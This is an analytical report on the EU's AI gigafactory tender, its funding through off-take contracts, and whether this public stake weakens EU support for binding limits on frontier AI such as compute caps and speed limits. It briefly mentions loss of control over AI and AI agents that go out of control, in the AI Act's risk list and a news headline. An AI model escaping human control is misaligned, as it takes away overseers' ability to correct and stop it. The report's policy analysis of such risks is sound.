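# The EU's AI gigafactories and its support for binding limits on frontier AI

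## InvestAI, AI Factories and gigafactories

InvestAI is an initiative that the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), launched in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe. Of that, €20 billion is for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites that private companies are to build and run with public support. European governments plan to help pay for these sites, which will be able to train very large AI models. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the dangers those models pose, and a European regulator supervises these developers.

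### How to measure computing power

Developers train an AI model by having computers process a large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Many developers do not publish this figure, so Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a collection built on data from the research group Epoch AI, includes many estimates. Researchers calculate these from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from the number of operations that the model's design implies. Even the estimates Epoch AI is most confident in may be off by a factor of three in either direction.

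A computer's speed is a different quantity, the number of operations it performs per second. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich in western Germany, was the first in Europe to reach one exaflop, or a billion billion operations, per second. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, says in its press release *JUPITER* (2025) that everyone on Earth would have to do one calculation a second for about four years to match one second of the machine's work. The one-exaflop figure is for the precise arithmetic used in scientific simulations. AI training can use much less precise numbers, and with these JUPITER's peak speed is up to 80 exaflops per second.

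Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, or about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and is a useful baseline for comparing larger systems.

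Companies outside Europe do most frontier development, the training of models at or beyond the highest capability yet reached. The five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026 are all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Leading Chinese laboratories compete with them with less computing capacity. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, though newer models may well have used more, as the companies disclose little. JUPITER would need about ten weeks to match the Grok 4 run at its theoretical peak, and in practice several times as long, because real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak. The largest AI data centre listed by Epoch AI at the time, an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, or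 29 JUPITERs.

### The announcement in Paris

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, launched InvestAI on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of heads of government and technology companies. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had spoken a few minutes earlier. Stieffatre reported in *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* that Vance warned the EU against "excessive" regulation of American companies.

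Von der Leyen told the audience that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was for action. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she also defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones, and said that safety is in the interest of business. Immediately afterwards, she promised to cut red tape. She offered both money for computing and lighter regulation in the speech, but did not present either as a reason for the other.

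The plan was for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. In the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), von der Leyen likened the partnership to "a CERN for AI", referring to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share one accelerator. She meant that researchers and small companies would get access to machines that only the largest firms can afford. The comparison is loose in other respects, because CERN is a public laboratory funded by its member states, whereas companies will run the gigafactories and sell computing time.

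Most of the €200 billion was never going to be public money:

- About €150 billion consisted of pledges from the European AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies. Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) names Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral among them.
- The remaining €50 billion was the EU's "top-up". According to Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a note from a Brussels-watching think tank, the €20 billion for gigafactories sits inside this part.

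Even the top-up was an amount the EU hoped to mobilise, and no one had voted to provide it. The European Commission planned to take its initial contribution from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for technology. It wanted the EU budget to absorb some of the risk so that private investors would put in the rest. Von der Leyen used the name InvestAI in her speech for the €50 billion, while the Commission used it in an announcement the same day for the whole €200 billion.

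### What EuroHPC and the AI Factories do

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) became responsible for delivering the promised machines. It is an EU body in Luxembourg, set up in 2018, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. Its slides *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) list 37 participating states, the Commission and three private members on its governing board. JUPITER was funded in the usual way, with EuroHPC paying half of the cost and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia splitting the other half. In November 2026 the machine was fifth in the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers.

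EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI Factories. An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre suited to AI, with staff who help outsiders use it. A start-up that wants to train a model can apply for computing time and get help with preparing its data, training its employees and finding technical expertise. This support is free for start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. ERA Portal Austria's *EU expands AI Factories network and launches AI Antennas* (2025) lists sites in 16 member states after EuroHPC picked the last six in October 2025. Another 13 "antennas" extend the services to places without a factory.

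Gigafactories differ from AI Factories in size, ownership and users. The largest AI Factories will have about 25,000 advanced chips, and a gigafactory must have three to four times as many. A gigafactory will cost €4–5 billion, far too much for EuroHPC to buy outright, so a consortium of companies owns the project and public bodies are large, early customers for its computing time. AI Factories serve mainly researchers and small firms, while a gigafactory needs commercial customers to stay in business and may rent capacity to large cloud companies, including non-European ones.

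Gigafactories also differ from AI Factories in purpose, which matters for any question about limits. In the recitals of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law that made gigafactories possible, the Council of the European Union reasoned that the best AI Factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models" and that the next generation of frontier models will probably need the larger sites. The legal case for gigafactories therefore rests on frontier development. This is in slight tension with von der Leyen's advice in Paris that Europe should concentrate on using AI in industry. The official documents still include both aims, and a site with 100,000 chips can serve either.

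### From promise to tender

EuroHPC could not start buying immediately because its founding regulation covered supercomputers and AI Factories but gave it no sufficient basis for supporting gigafactories. While lawyers worked on the legal basis, the Commission put out an informal call for expressions of interest. By June 2025 the call had drawn 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission, which called the response overwhelming. However, the expressions of interest were not binding, so companies risked little by submitting them.

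The Commission proposed the necessary amendment on 15 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted position on proposal for a regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* dates the Council's position to 9 December and the final adoption to 16 January 2026. The new regulation gave EuroHPC a gigafactory "pillar" and capped the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. Participating states must contribute at least as much as the EU.

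The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, later than planned. EuroHPC JU had told interested companies to expect it in February or later, and in its March slides it promised the call for spring. By the time the call opened, the plan had grown from the four sites of the Paris announcement to "up to seven", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly.

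EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for four medium sites with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each, about three times JUPITER's capacity, and three large sites with at least 100,000 each, about four times its capacity. The winners may begin with 25,000 at a medium site and 40,000 at a large one. A medium gigafactory could thus open at roughly the size of JUPITER, and its growth to full size depends on an EU budget that does not begin until 2028. If all seven sites reached their full-size minimum and grew no further, they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total, less than the New Carlisle data centre alone had in mid-2026.

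EuroHPC first asked for bids by 12 November, then moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December 2026. The deadline for medium sites is now 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to get the money through their national budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). According to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026), one group of bidders, made up of Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton, wants to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden and run them as a single gigafactory.

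EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners early in 2027 and to have the sites operating within 18 months. As of December 2026, it has not selected any gigafactories, and none exist. Any effect of the gigafactories on EU policy in 2025 and 2026 would therefore have come from the plan and from the hopes and commitments that governments and companies had attached to it. Such an effect is possible, since politicians defend plans too, but it is harder to detect than the influence of an operating factory with employees.

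### The AI Act and the institutions behind it

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, where a faulty system can seriously harm the people it assesses. A separate part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and its strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, a threshold one-fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI among the dangers that developers of these models must address. The EU has already amended the Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed some duties and simplified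 others. Law and Internet Foundation's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* dates the Omnibus to 24 July 2026.

The Commission proposes such laws, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament then amend and adopt most of them together, as they did with the AI Act. For the gigafactory regulation, the Council decides alone and only has to ask for Parliament's opinion, which Parliament gave on 17 December 2025 in *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). Members of Parliament therefore had as much say as the Council over the rules for AI but very little over the gigafactories, so the EU did not act as a single decision-maker weighing its investments against its principles.

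The Commission comes closest to being a single decision-maker, because it works on both investment and regulation. It launched InvestAI, sits on EuroHPC's board and will have representatives on the public body that oversees each gigafactory. It also contains the AI Office, which according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office can evaluate models, demand information and changes from their developers, and impose sanctions. If the investment has influenced the EU's attitude to regulation, this most likely happened within the Commission.

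The EU published the Digital Omnibus on 24 July 2026, EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July, and the AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August. The timing means little, since the AI Act had set the August date two years earlier and the tender was months late. The official view is that gigafactories and AI regulation belong together. The Council opened the recitals of its gigafactory regulation with the AI Act and credited the EU with "setting guardrails and developing global governance", and EuroHPC requires every gigafactory project to comply with the Act.

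Asking bidders to comply with today's rules is fairly easy, however. A binding limit, meaning a legally enforceable rule that can stop a developer from training or releasing a model, would be harder to ask for, because it could restrict the work that the Council gave as the reason for building gigafactories. Has the EU become less willing to support such limits? If so, is it because of the prospect of owning a share in that work, or would support have fallen anyway under pressure from Washington and from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness?

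## What it would mean for investment to weaken support for limits

The worry is that a government which helps to pay for very large computing sites will come to oppose rules that could leave them idle. Applied to the EU, this argument has five premises:

1. Public bodies have a real stake in large-scale AI computing. They would lose money, capacity or political credit if someone restricted the use of the sites.
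2. Binding limits on frontier development would damage that stake.
3. The stake reaches the people who decide the EU's position on limits, through their budgets, their duties or their reputations.
4. The EU's support for binding limits has fallen since February 2025, when the Commission launched InvestAI.
5. The stake caused the fall, and not something else.

Premises 1 to 3 amount to a motive for weakening support, which proves little by itself, since politicians sometimes regulate industries they have also subsidised. Nor is a fall in support enough, because pressure from Washington could have caused it without any gigafactories. The argument depends on all five premises, so someone who thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at only about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

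### A ladder of rules

Politicians use words like "guardrails" for anything from a reporting requirement to a ban, so this section needs to specify which rules count as limits. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What it means for a developer | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Must publish or report facts about the model | No |
| Risk assessment | Must look for dangers and reduce them | Not by itself |
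| Power to withdraw | Must take a model off the market if the regulator orders it | Yes, usually after training |
| Licensing | Needs permission before training or release | Yes, case by case |
| Compute cap | May not train, or build computing clusters, above a stated size | Yes, everything above the line |
| Moratorium | May not do frontier development at all until the ban ends | Yes |

The strongest power in the AI Act is the power to withdraw a model, which only just counts as a binding limit. A regulator can hold this power for years without using it, and by the time it acts, the developer has usually paid for the computing time. The owner of a computing site therefore has much less to fear from withdrawal than from a cap, which prevents the training run before anyone rents the chips.

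The order is only rough, because a high enough cap restricts very little. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Some of those models advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would have blocked Grok 4, which took about five times that much, but allowed most of those Claude models. A strict licensing authority could easily have restricted developers more than that cap.

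### Proposals to cap or ban large training runs

The most detailed recent proposal for the top of the ladder comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Its aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set two thresholds for training compute:

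- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement would prohibit training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval, and the authorities would monitor the run.

Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft thus combines a cap with a licensing system, and since every current frontier model is far above the cap, it also amounts to a moratorium on frontier development. The cap is a tenth of the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. JUPITER, running at its theoretical peak, would reach it in about three and a half hours. The draft would have prohibited training even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4×10^24 FLOP.

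MIRI chose such a low number partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, as it explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Better algorithms and data also make a model of any given size more capable each year, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research on algorithms as well.

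The draft's rule on hardware would affect gigafactories most directly. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A large gigafactory must have at least 100,000. It could presumably still operate, because the draft allows people to keep using existing AI, but inspectors would have access to the chips and check that nobody was training a forbidden model.

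An older draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a similar two-level design. Countries would regulate systems above a "Danger Threshold" and prohibit those above a "Moratorium Threshold". The prohibition would cover developing, possessing and using these systems for civilian or military purposes.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, found that treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than laws do, but the thresholds serve different purposes. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP determines who must assess risks, while MIRI's proposed threshold of 10^24 FLOP would determine which training runs are illegal, so a government could support the first and strongly oppose the second.

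A cap also needs enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sorts the proposals into two groups. Governments could restrict who gets large amounts of computing power through licences, export controls and supply-chain checks. Or they could regulate the hardware itself, so that an authorised person or an automatic mechanism controls any cluster above a certain size. The white paper calls the result a "Compute Pause Button". Applying this to a gigafactory would mean installing a pause mechanism in a facility that European taxpayers had helped to fund.

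Licensing is a less drastic alternative, but Scher and colleagues reject it because nobody knows how to give advanced AI human values, so a licensing authority would have no sound basis for approving a superintelligence. This objection is much weaker for models that regulators can already test.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They would also put the United States and China in charge, with other countries joining later. The EU's silence about such a plan is therefore poor evidence that investment has weakened its support for limits, especially since almost every other government has been silent too.

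### Limits on capability and speed

In the autumn of 2026 leaders of American AI companies proposed limits of their own. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits for the whole industry based on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words (or pieces of words) that actually came next, then

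perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better models score lower, so under Pachocki's limit developers would not go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. It proposes a voluntary agreement, so its limits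 would not be binding, by the definition used here, without a law behind them.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity was enough. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. It does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Kaplan also thought that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

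In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose parameters anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity still improved over time, about half as fast as the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds at the frontier, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

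In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for American legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve future ones, a delay that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

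A legal speed limit has no obvious place on the ladder. It would be binding, since it could stop a company from taking the next step for a while, but it need not restrict the size of any training run. An EU government could therefore support a speed limit and still expect its gigafactories to find customers. Someone who looked only for support for compute caps would miss that position.

### Four signs of willingness

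Observers can only infer the EU's willingness to support limits from its laws, enforcement, negotiating positions and public statements, and these can conflict.

Laws are the strongest evidence of support for limits, because many people have to agree to them and they are hard to change. They are also slow to reflect changes in support. The EU adopted the AI Act before InvestAI existed, so the Act shows how willing an earlier set of politicians was to impose limits. Enforcement shows whether a regulator will confront a powerful company, but the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is no earlier record to compare with. A negotiating position can be revealing when the negotiator gives something up to hold it, but it may also be a bargaining move or a guess at what the Americans will accept.

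Public statements change fastest and require the least commitment. In September 2026 von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to the headline of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU would invite the AI companies to discuss how public authorities could help them do this. Three weeks later, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, declared the existing rules perfectly adequate for AI agents that go out of control. The two statements are compatible, since an official can want companies to slow down and see no need for a new law. But von der Leyen's speech is evidence of support for slower development, which is weaker than support for a binding limit, and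 Virkkunen's remark suggests that the Commission was not in a hurry to back such a limit.

Where the signs disagree, laws and enforcement deserve more weight than speeches, with some allowance for the delay.

### Hard cases

If the EU did not ask for a compute cap in 2024, its failure to ask for one in 2026 is not a decline in support, however disappointing MIRI may find it. Any decline should be measured from the level of limits the EU had already supported, which in its own law is the power to withdraw a model.

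The EU's support for limits can also seem to weaken when only others have changed their positions. In his first essay on the subject, in September 2026, Amodei asked for outside evaluators and government help with coordination on safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025. If American companies now ask for more than the AI Act requires, the EU will seem less ambitious than before.

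It is also possible that support would have grown without the investment. The change that an observer sees is the sum of two effects:

observed change = effect of the investment + effect of everything else.

Suppose that alarming incidents raised support by three points on some scale and the gigafactories lowered it by two. The record would show a rise of one point, so premise 4 would be false even though the investment had weakened support. To cover this case, premise 4 has to become "support is lower than it would have been", which no one can determine from the record alone. Such offsetting effects are a serious possibility for 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies themselves asked for limits.

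Lawmakers who delay rules that do not concern frontier models, for example by giving the makers of recruitment software another year to comply, may be in a deregulatory mood, but they have not become less willing to stop a dangerous model. The Digital Omnibus on AI therefore counts towards premise 4 only where it affects the most capable models.

A state may also want limits only on its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests coordinating first among democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. He writes in his second essay that, under this plan, the United States would also maintain export controls, which restrict China's access to chips but not America's. A European version might be a cap just above the largest model that any European company trains. Such a cap would constrain American companies, so the EU's support for it would be weak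 evidence that it accepts limits in general. A better test is whether the EU would accept the same rule at its own sites.

Before InvestAI, Europe had little frontier development to restrict, so supporting limits required little sacrifice. If the EU's support faded once it had gigafactories to fill, that would show its earlier support had been shallow. Premise 5 would still be true, because the stake would have caused the change, but less support would have been lost than it seemed.

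### Evidence for and against each premise

The best evidence for premise 1 would be signed contracts and budget lines, especially multi-year commitments to buy computing time. Speeches that present gigafactories as an achievement suggest that governments have political credit at risk, but they are weaker evidence. If governments can still withdraw without losing much, or if private investors carry nearly all of the losses, the governments' stake is small.

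Whether premise 2 is true depends on the gigafactory's customers. It would be true of a site whose business plan relies on training frontier models, but mostly false of one that runs existing models for hospitals and manufacturers. It also depends on the rule, since a cap at 10^24 FLOP would affect the same site very differently from an unused power of withdrawal.

Premise 3 is about people, so minutes or internal memos in which officials discuss the gigafactories while settling their position on limits would confirm it. Lobbying on frontier rules by companies in the bidding consortia would also confirm it, though less directly. The premise would be much weaker if the officials who negotiate on limits had no responsibility for the gigafactories and no contact with the officials who do.

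Testing premise 4 requires comparing the same kind of rule and the same sign of willingness before and after February 2025. Narrower powers over frontier models would confirm the premise, as would the AI Office choosing to ignore a clear breach or EU negotiators dropping a demand. Unchanged powers and vigorous enforcement would count heavily against it.

Premise 5 is the hardest to establish. If a minister opposed a cap and named the gigafactories as the reason, that would nearly settle the question for that government, but ministers rarely say this. Timing helps a little, since InvestAI cannot have caused a retreat that began before February 2025. Comparing countries may help more. If the stake matters, support for limits should have fallen more in the eighteen member states that have signed the agreement to buy computing time than in the nine that have not. Even then, a government that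 is keen on AI might both sign the agreement and dislike limits, without either causing the other.

If the EU retreats from limits, which rules it relaxes may help show whether the gigafactories are the reason. A stake in large computing sites gives officials a reason to resist caps on large training runs, but hardly any reason to relax rules on recruitment software. If the EU softened its position on frontier models and held firm elsewhere, the gigafactories would be a likely cause. If it relaxed all its AI rules at once, a general turn towards deregulation would be a better explanation, especially if governments without such sites did the same.

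## How much public money is at stake

At the end of 2026, the EU has firmly set aside €1 billion for gigafactories and will not pay any of it until a site is running. The financial case for premise 1, that public bodies have a real stake in the sites, is therefore weak for now. It could become much stronger after 2027, when up to €4 billion more may follow. The capacity and political credit at stake are harder to value in money and probably matter more.

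### Firm, conditional and hoped-for sums

The headline figure for the tender was €30 billion, but the EU had committed only roughly €1 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Most of the difference depends on private investors and on an EU budget that does not exist yet.

EuroHPC JU split the public support into two phases. The EU will fund the first from its 2021–2027 long-term budget and would fund the second, the expansion to full size, from the next long-term budget. The table shows the most that the EU would pay.

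| | Each medium site | Each large site | Four medium and three large sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase (firm) | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Expansion (conditional) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Both phases | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

The firm total is (4 × €100 million) + (3 × €200 million) = €1 billion. Matching money from the states brings the public total to €2 billion for the first phase and about €10 billion for both phases. EuroHPC JU also expects more than €20 billion from private investors, but that money is uncertain because no consortium has won a contract yet.

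The €4 billion will be available only if the EU adopts its 2028–2034 budget, sets up a successor to EuroHPC and approves the money each year, and if each consortium has met its first-phase obligations. The contract legally binds the EU only for the first phase, so the EU could drop four-fifths of its planned contribution without breaching the contract.

The €30 billion is also an odd sum because it adds €10 billion of public purchases to €20 billion of private investment, as if governments were helping to build the sites, when they have only promised to buy computing time. Each consortium has to pay for the building, equipment and running costs, and the public money arrives later, as it delivers that computing time. At €4–5 billion or more per site, the seven consortia would have to find about €28–35 billion themselves and then earn part of it back from public customers.

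The firm €1 billion comes to €200 million a year over five years, around a thousandth of the EU's annual budget. Public bodies have committed more to the AI Factories, for which EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a total investment of €2.6 billion. That money has gone into machines that exist or are on order, but most are too small for frontier development, so a limit on the largest training runs would hardly affect this larger investment.

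### The 17% cap

The amounts in the table are ceilings. In each phase the EU pays the lower of two figures:

EU contribution = min(ceiling, 0.17 × cost of computing equipment).

Computing equipment means the chips, storage, networks, racks and software, plus the cooling and power components that serve them directly. It does not include the building, site preparation or electricity bills.

For a large site with €5 billion of equipment, the cap is 0.17 × €5 billion = €850 million, so the EU could not pay the full €1 billion. The consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to get that much. A medium site would reach its ceiling of €500 million at about €2.9 billion.

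With €4 billion of equipment, the cap would be €680 million. This may be more realistic, because EuroHPC's estimate of €4–5 billion covers more than equipment. If each of the seven sites had €4 billion of equipment, the EU would pay €680 million for each large site and €500 million for each medium one, or about €4 billion in total. The total would reach €5 billion only if the consortia built larger sites than the estimate implies.

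The same rule applies to the firm funding. A large site would need about €1.2 billion of equipment in the first phase to receive its €200 million, and a medium site would need about €590 million to receive its €100 million.

With equal contributions from the EU and the states, public purchases can reach 34% of the cost of the equipment. A state may buy more computing time, but the extra purchase must comply with the EU's state aid rules, which restrict subsidies to companies.

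### How the off-take contract works

An off-take contract is a promise to buy a facility's output, in this case computing time, at an agreed price once the facility operates. Solar and wind farms often have such contracts for their electricity. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with guaranteed purchases as an alternative. A later EuroHPC JU note would have let each consortium choose between the two. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the final tender offers only guaranteed purchases.

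The contract works as follows:

1. EuroHPC signs a framework contract with the winning consortium, on behalf of the EU and the states, and a first specific contract that fixes what they will buy in the first phase.
2. The consortium raises the money, builds the site and installs the chips. It has 18 months, during which the public buyers owe it nothing.
3. EuroHPC checks that the site is ready. Once the site passes, a payment period of five years begins.
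4. At the end of each quarter, the consortium bills the public buyers for the services it delivered in that quarter.
5. If money from the next EU budget becomes available, EuroHPC signs further contracts. The consortium then has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size and pass another check.

At a large site, 60% of the public buyers' first purchase is for computing time with tools for developing models, and 40% is for finished services, such as access to models that the site already hosts. At a medium site, the split is even. According to EuroHPC's preliminary June slides, the buyers may pass the computing time on to others or resell it.

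In the first phase of a large site, the EU and the states would together pay €400 million over 20 quarters, or €20 million a quarter if they spread it evenly. Money that arrives years later is worth less to a company that has to borrow in the meantime. If the consortium's financing costs 8% a year and the site takes the full 18 months to build, the payments are worth

Σ €20 million ÷ 1.08^(1.5 + k/4), for k = 1 to 20, ≈ €293 million

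on the day the consortium signs. A grant of €400 million on that day would be worth the full amount. The missing €107 million is roughly what the consortium pays for carrying the risk and the delay, which under a grant would have fallen on taxpayers.

The promise has value even before any money is paid, because banks lend more readily to a company with a reliable customer. EuroHPC calls this "de-risking" and expects low prices in return.

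### Buyers, lenders and shareholders

How much a public body can lose depends heavily on its role, even if the sum is the same.

| Role of the public body | When it pays | If the site is never built | If a new rule closes the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of computing time | After each quarter of service | Owes nothing | Loses the remaining computing time but stops paying |
| Grant-giver | Before or during construction | Has to try to recover the grant | Has already spent the money |
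| Lender | Before or during construction | Recovers what it can from the borrower | Depends on what the chips and the building will sell for |
| Shareholder | Before or during construction | Loses its part of what the company has spent | Gets paid last and may lose everything |

If the EU commits €850 million to a site and a new rule closes it a year after it opens, the loss depends on how the EU funded it. If the EU was buying computing time in 20 quarterly payments, it would have spent €170 million for the year it received and would keep the other €680 million. If it had given a grant, it would have spent all €850 million for the same year of computing time. If it had bought shares, it could lose the whole €850 million. If it had made a loan, its loss would fall somewhere in between, depending on the second-hand price of AI chips.

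A shareholder also gains when the site does well, so it has a reason to want as many paying customers as possible, including those who train the largest models. A buyer has no share in the profits and mainly wants a cheap and reliable service. A shareholding therefore gives a government a much stronger financial reason to resist limits than an off-take contract does.

EuroHPC's tender makes the EU a buyer, but some public bodies are among the bidders. According to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), the Spanish bid for a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia includes SETT, a state-owned technology investor, and the Catalan government, alongside Telefónica, the builder ACS, Santander and the software company Multiverse Computing. The two public bodies would be partners in the project, so they would have more to lose than a customer.

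In December 2025, ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported that the European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, had agreed to advise the consortia on making their projects fit for lending, which could lead to loans from the bank. Counting only the off-take contracts therefore understates the possible public stake, perhaps by a lot, but there is no reliable total yet for loans and shareholdings.

### If a site is never built, or a rule restricts its use

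If a consortium wins and then fails to build, the EU and the states pay nothing for computing time. If EuroHPC selects no site in a country that has pledged money, that country is no longer bound by its pledge, but it can still choose to buy computing time from a site elsewhere.

In these cases, public bodies mostly lose computing capacity and political credit. Europe has no public machine that could replace a large gigafactory. The political credit is partly local. Móra la Nova has 3,309 inhabitants, and the nuclear power station at nearby Ascó is due to start closing in about four years. Tena reports in *Mora la Nova i el tren de la IA* that local politicians want the gigafactory to take over from the nuclear industry, while some residents are suspicious. A regional politician who has promised jobs there has a political stake in the project that does not appear in any budget.

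Until EuroHPC signs the contracts, which it plans to do in 2027, a binding limit would cost the public buyers no money. The whole period in which the investment is supposed to have weakened the EU's support for limits falls before then. A finance ministry would therefore not have needed to oppose a compute cap in 2026 to protect its gigafactory money.

After a site opens, the likeliest restriction would leave it running but forbid the largest training runs. The consortium could then still deliver most of what the public buyers have ordered, and they would go on paying for it. They could lose in two less obvious ways:

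- The price of computing time might fall if developers of frontier models needed less of it, and the public buyers would have agreed on theirs years earlier. If the market price halved, €200 million would buy what other customers got for €100 million. But computing gets cheaper anyway as chips improve, so buyers with long contracts already run this risk.
- The consortium might lose its commercial customers and go bankrupt. The public buyers would owe nothing for services they did not get, but they might come under strong pressure to rescue the site.

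How much a restriction would hurt the commercial side depends on who rents the rest of the capacity. More public money would also be at stake if a consortium could claim compensation for a change in the law.

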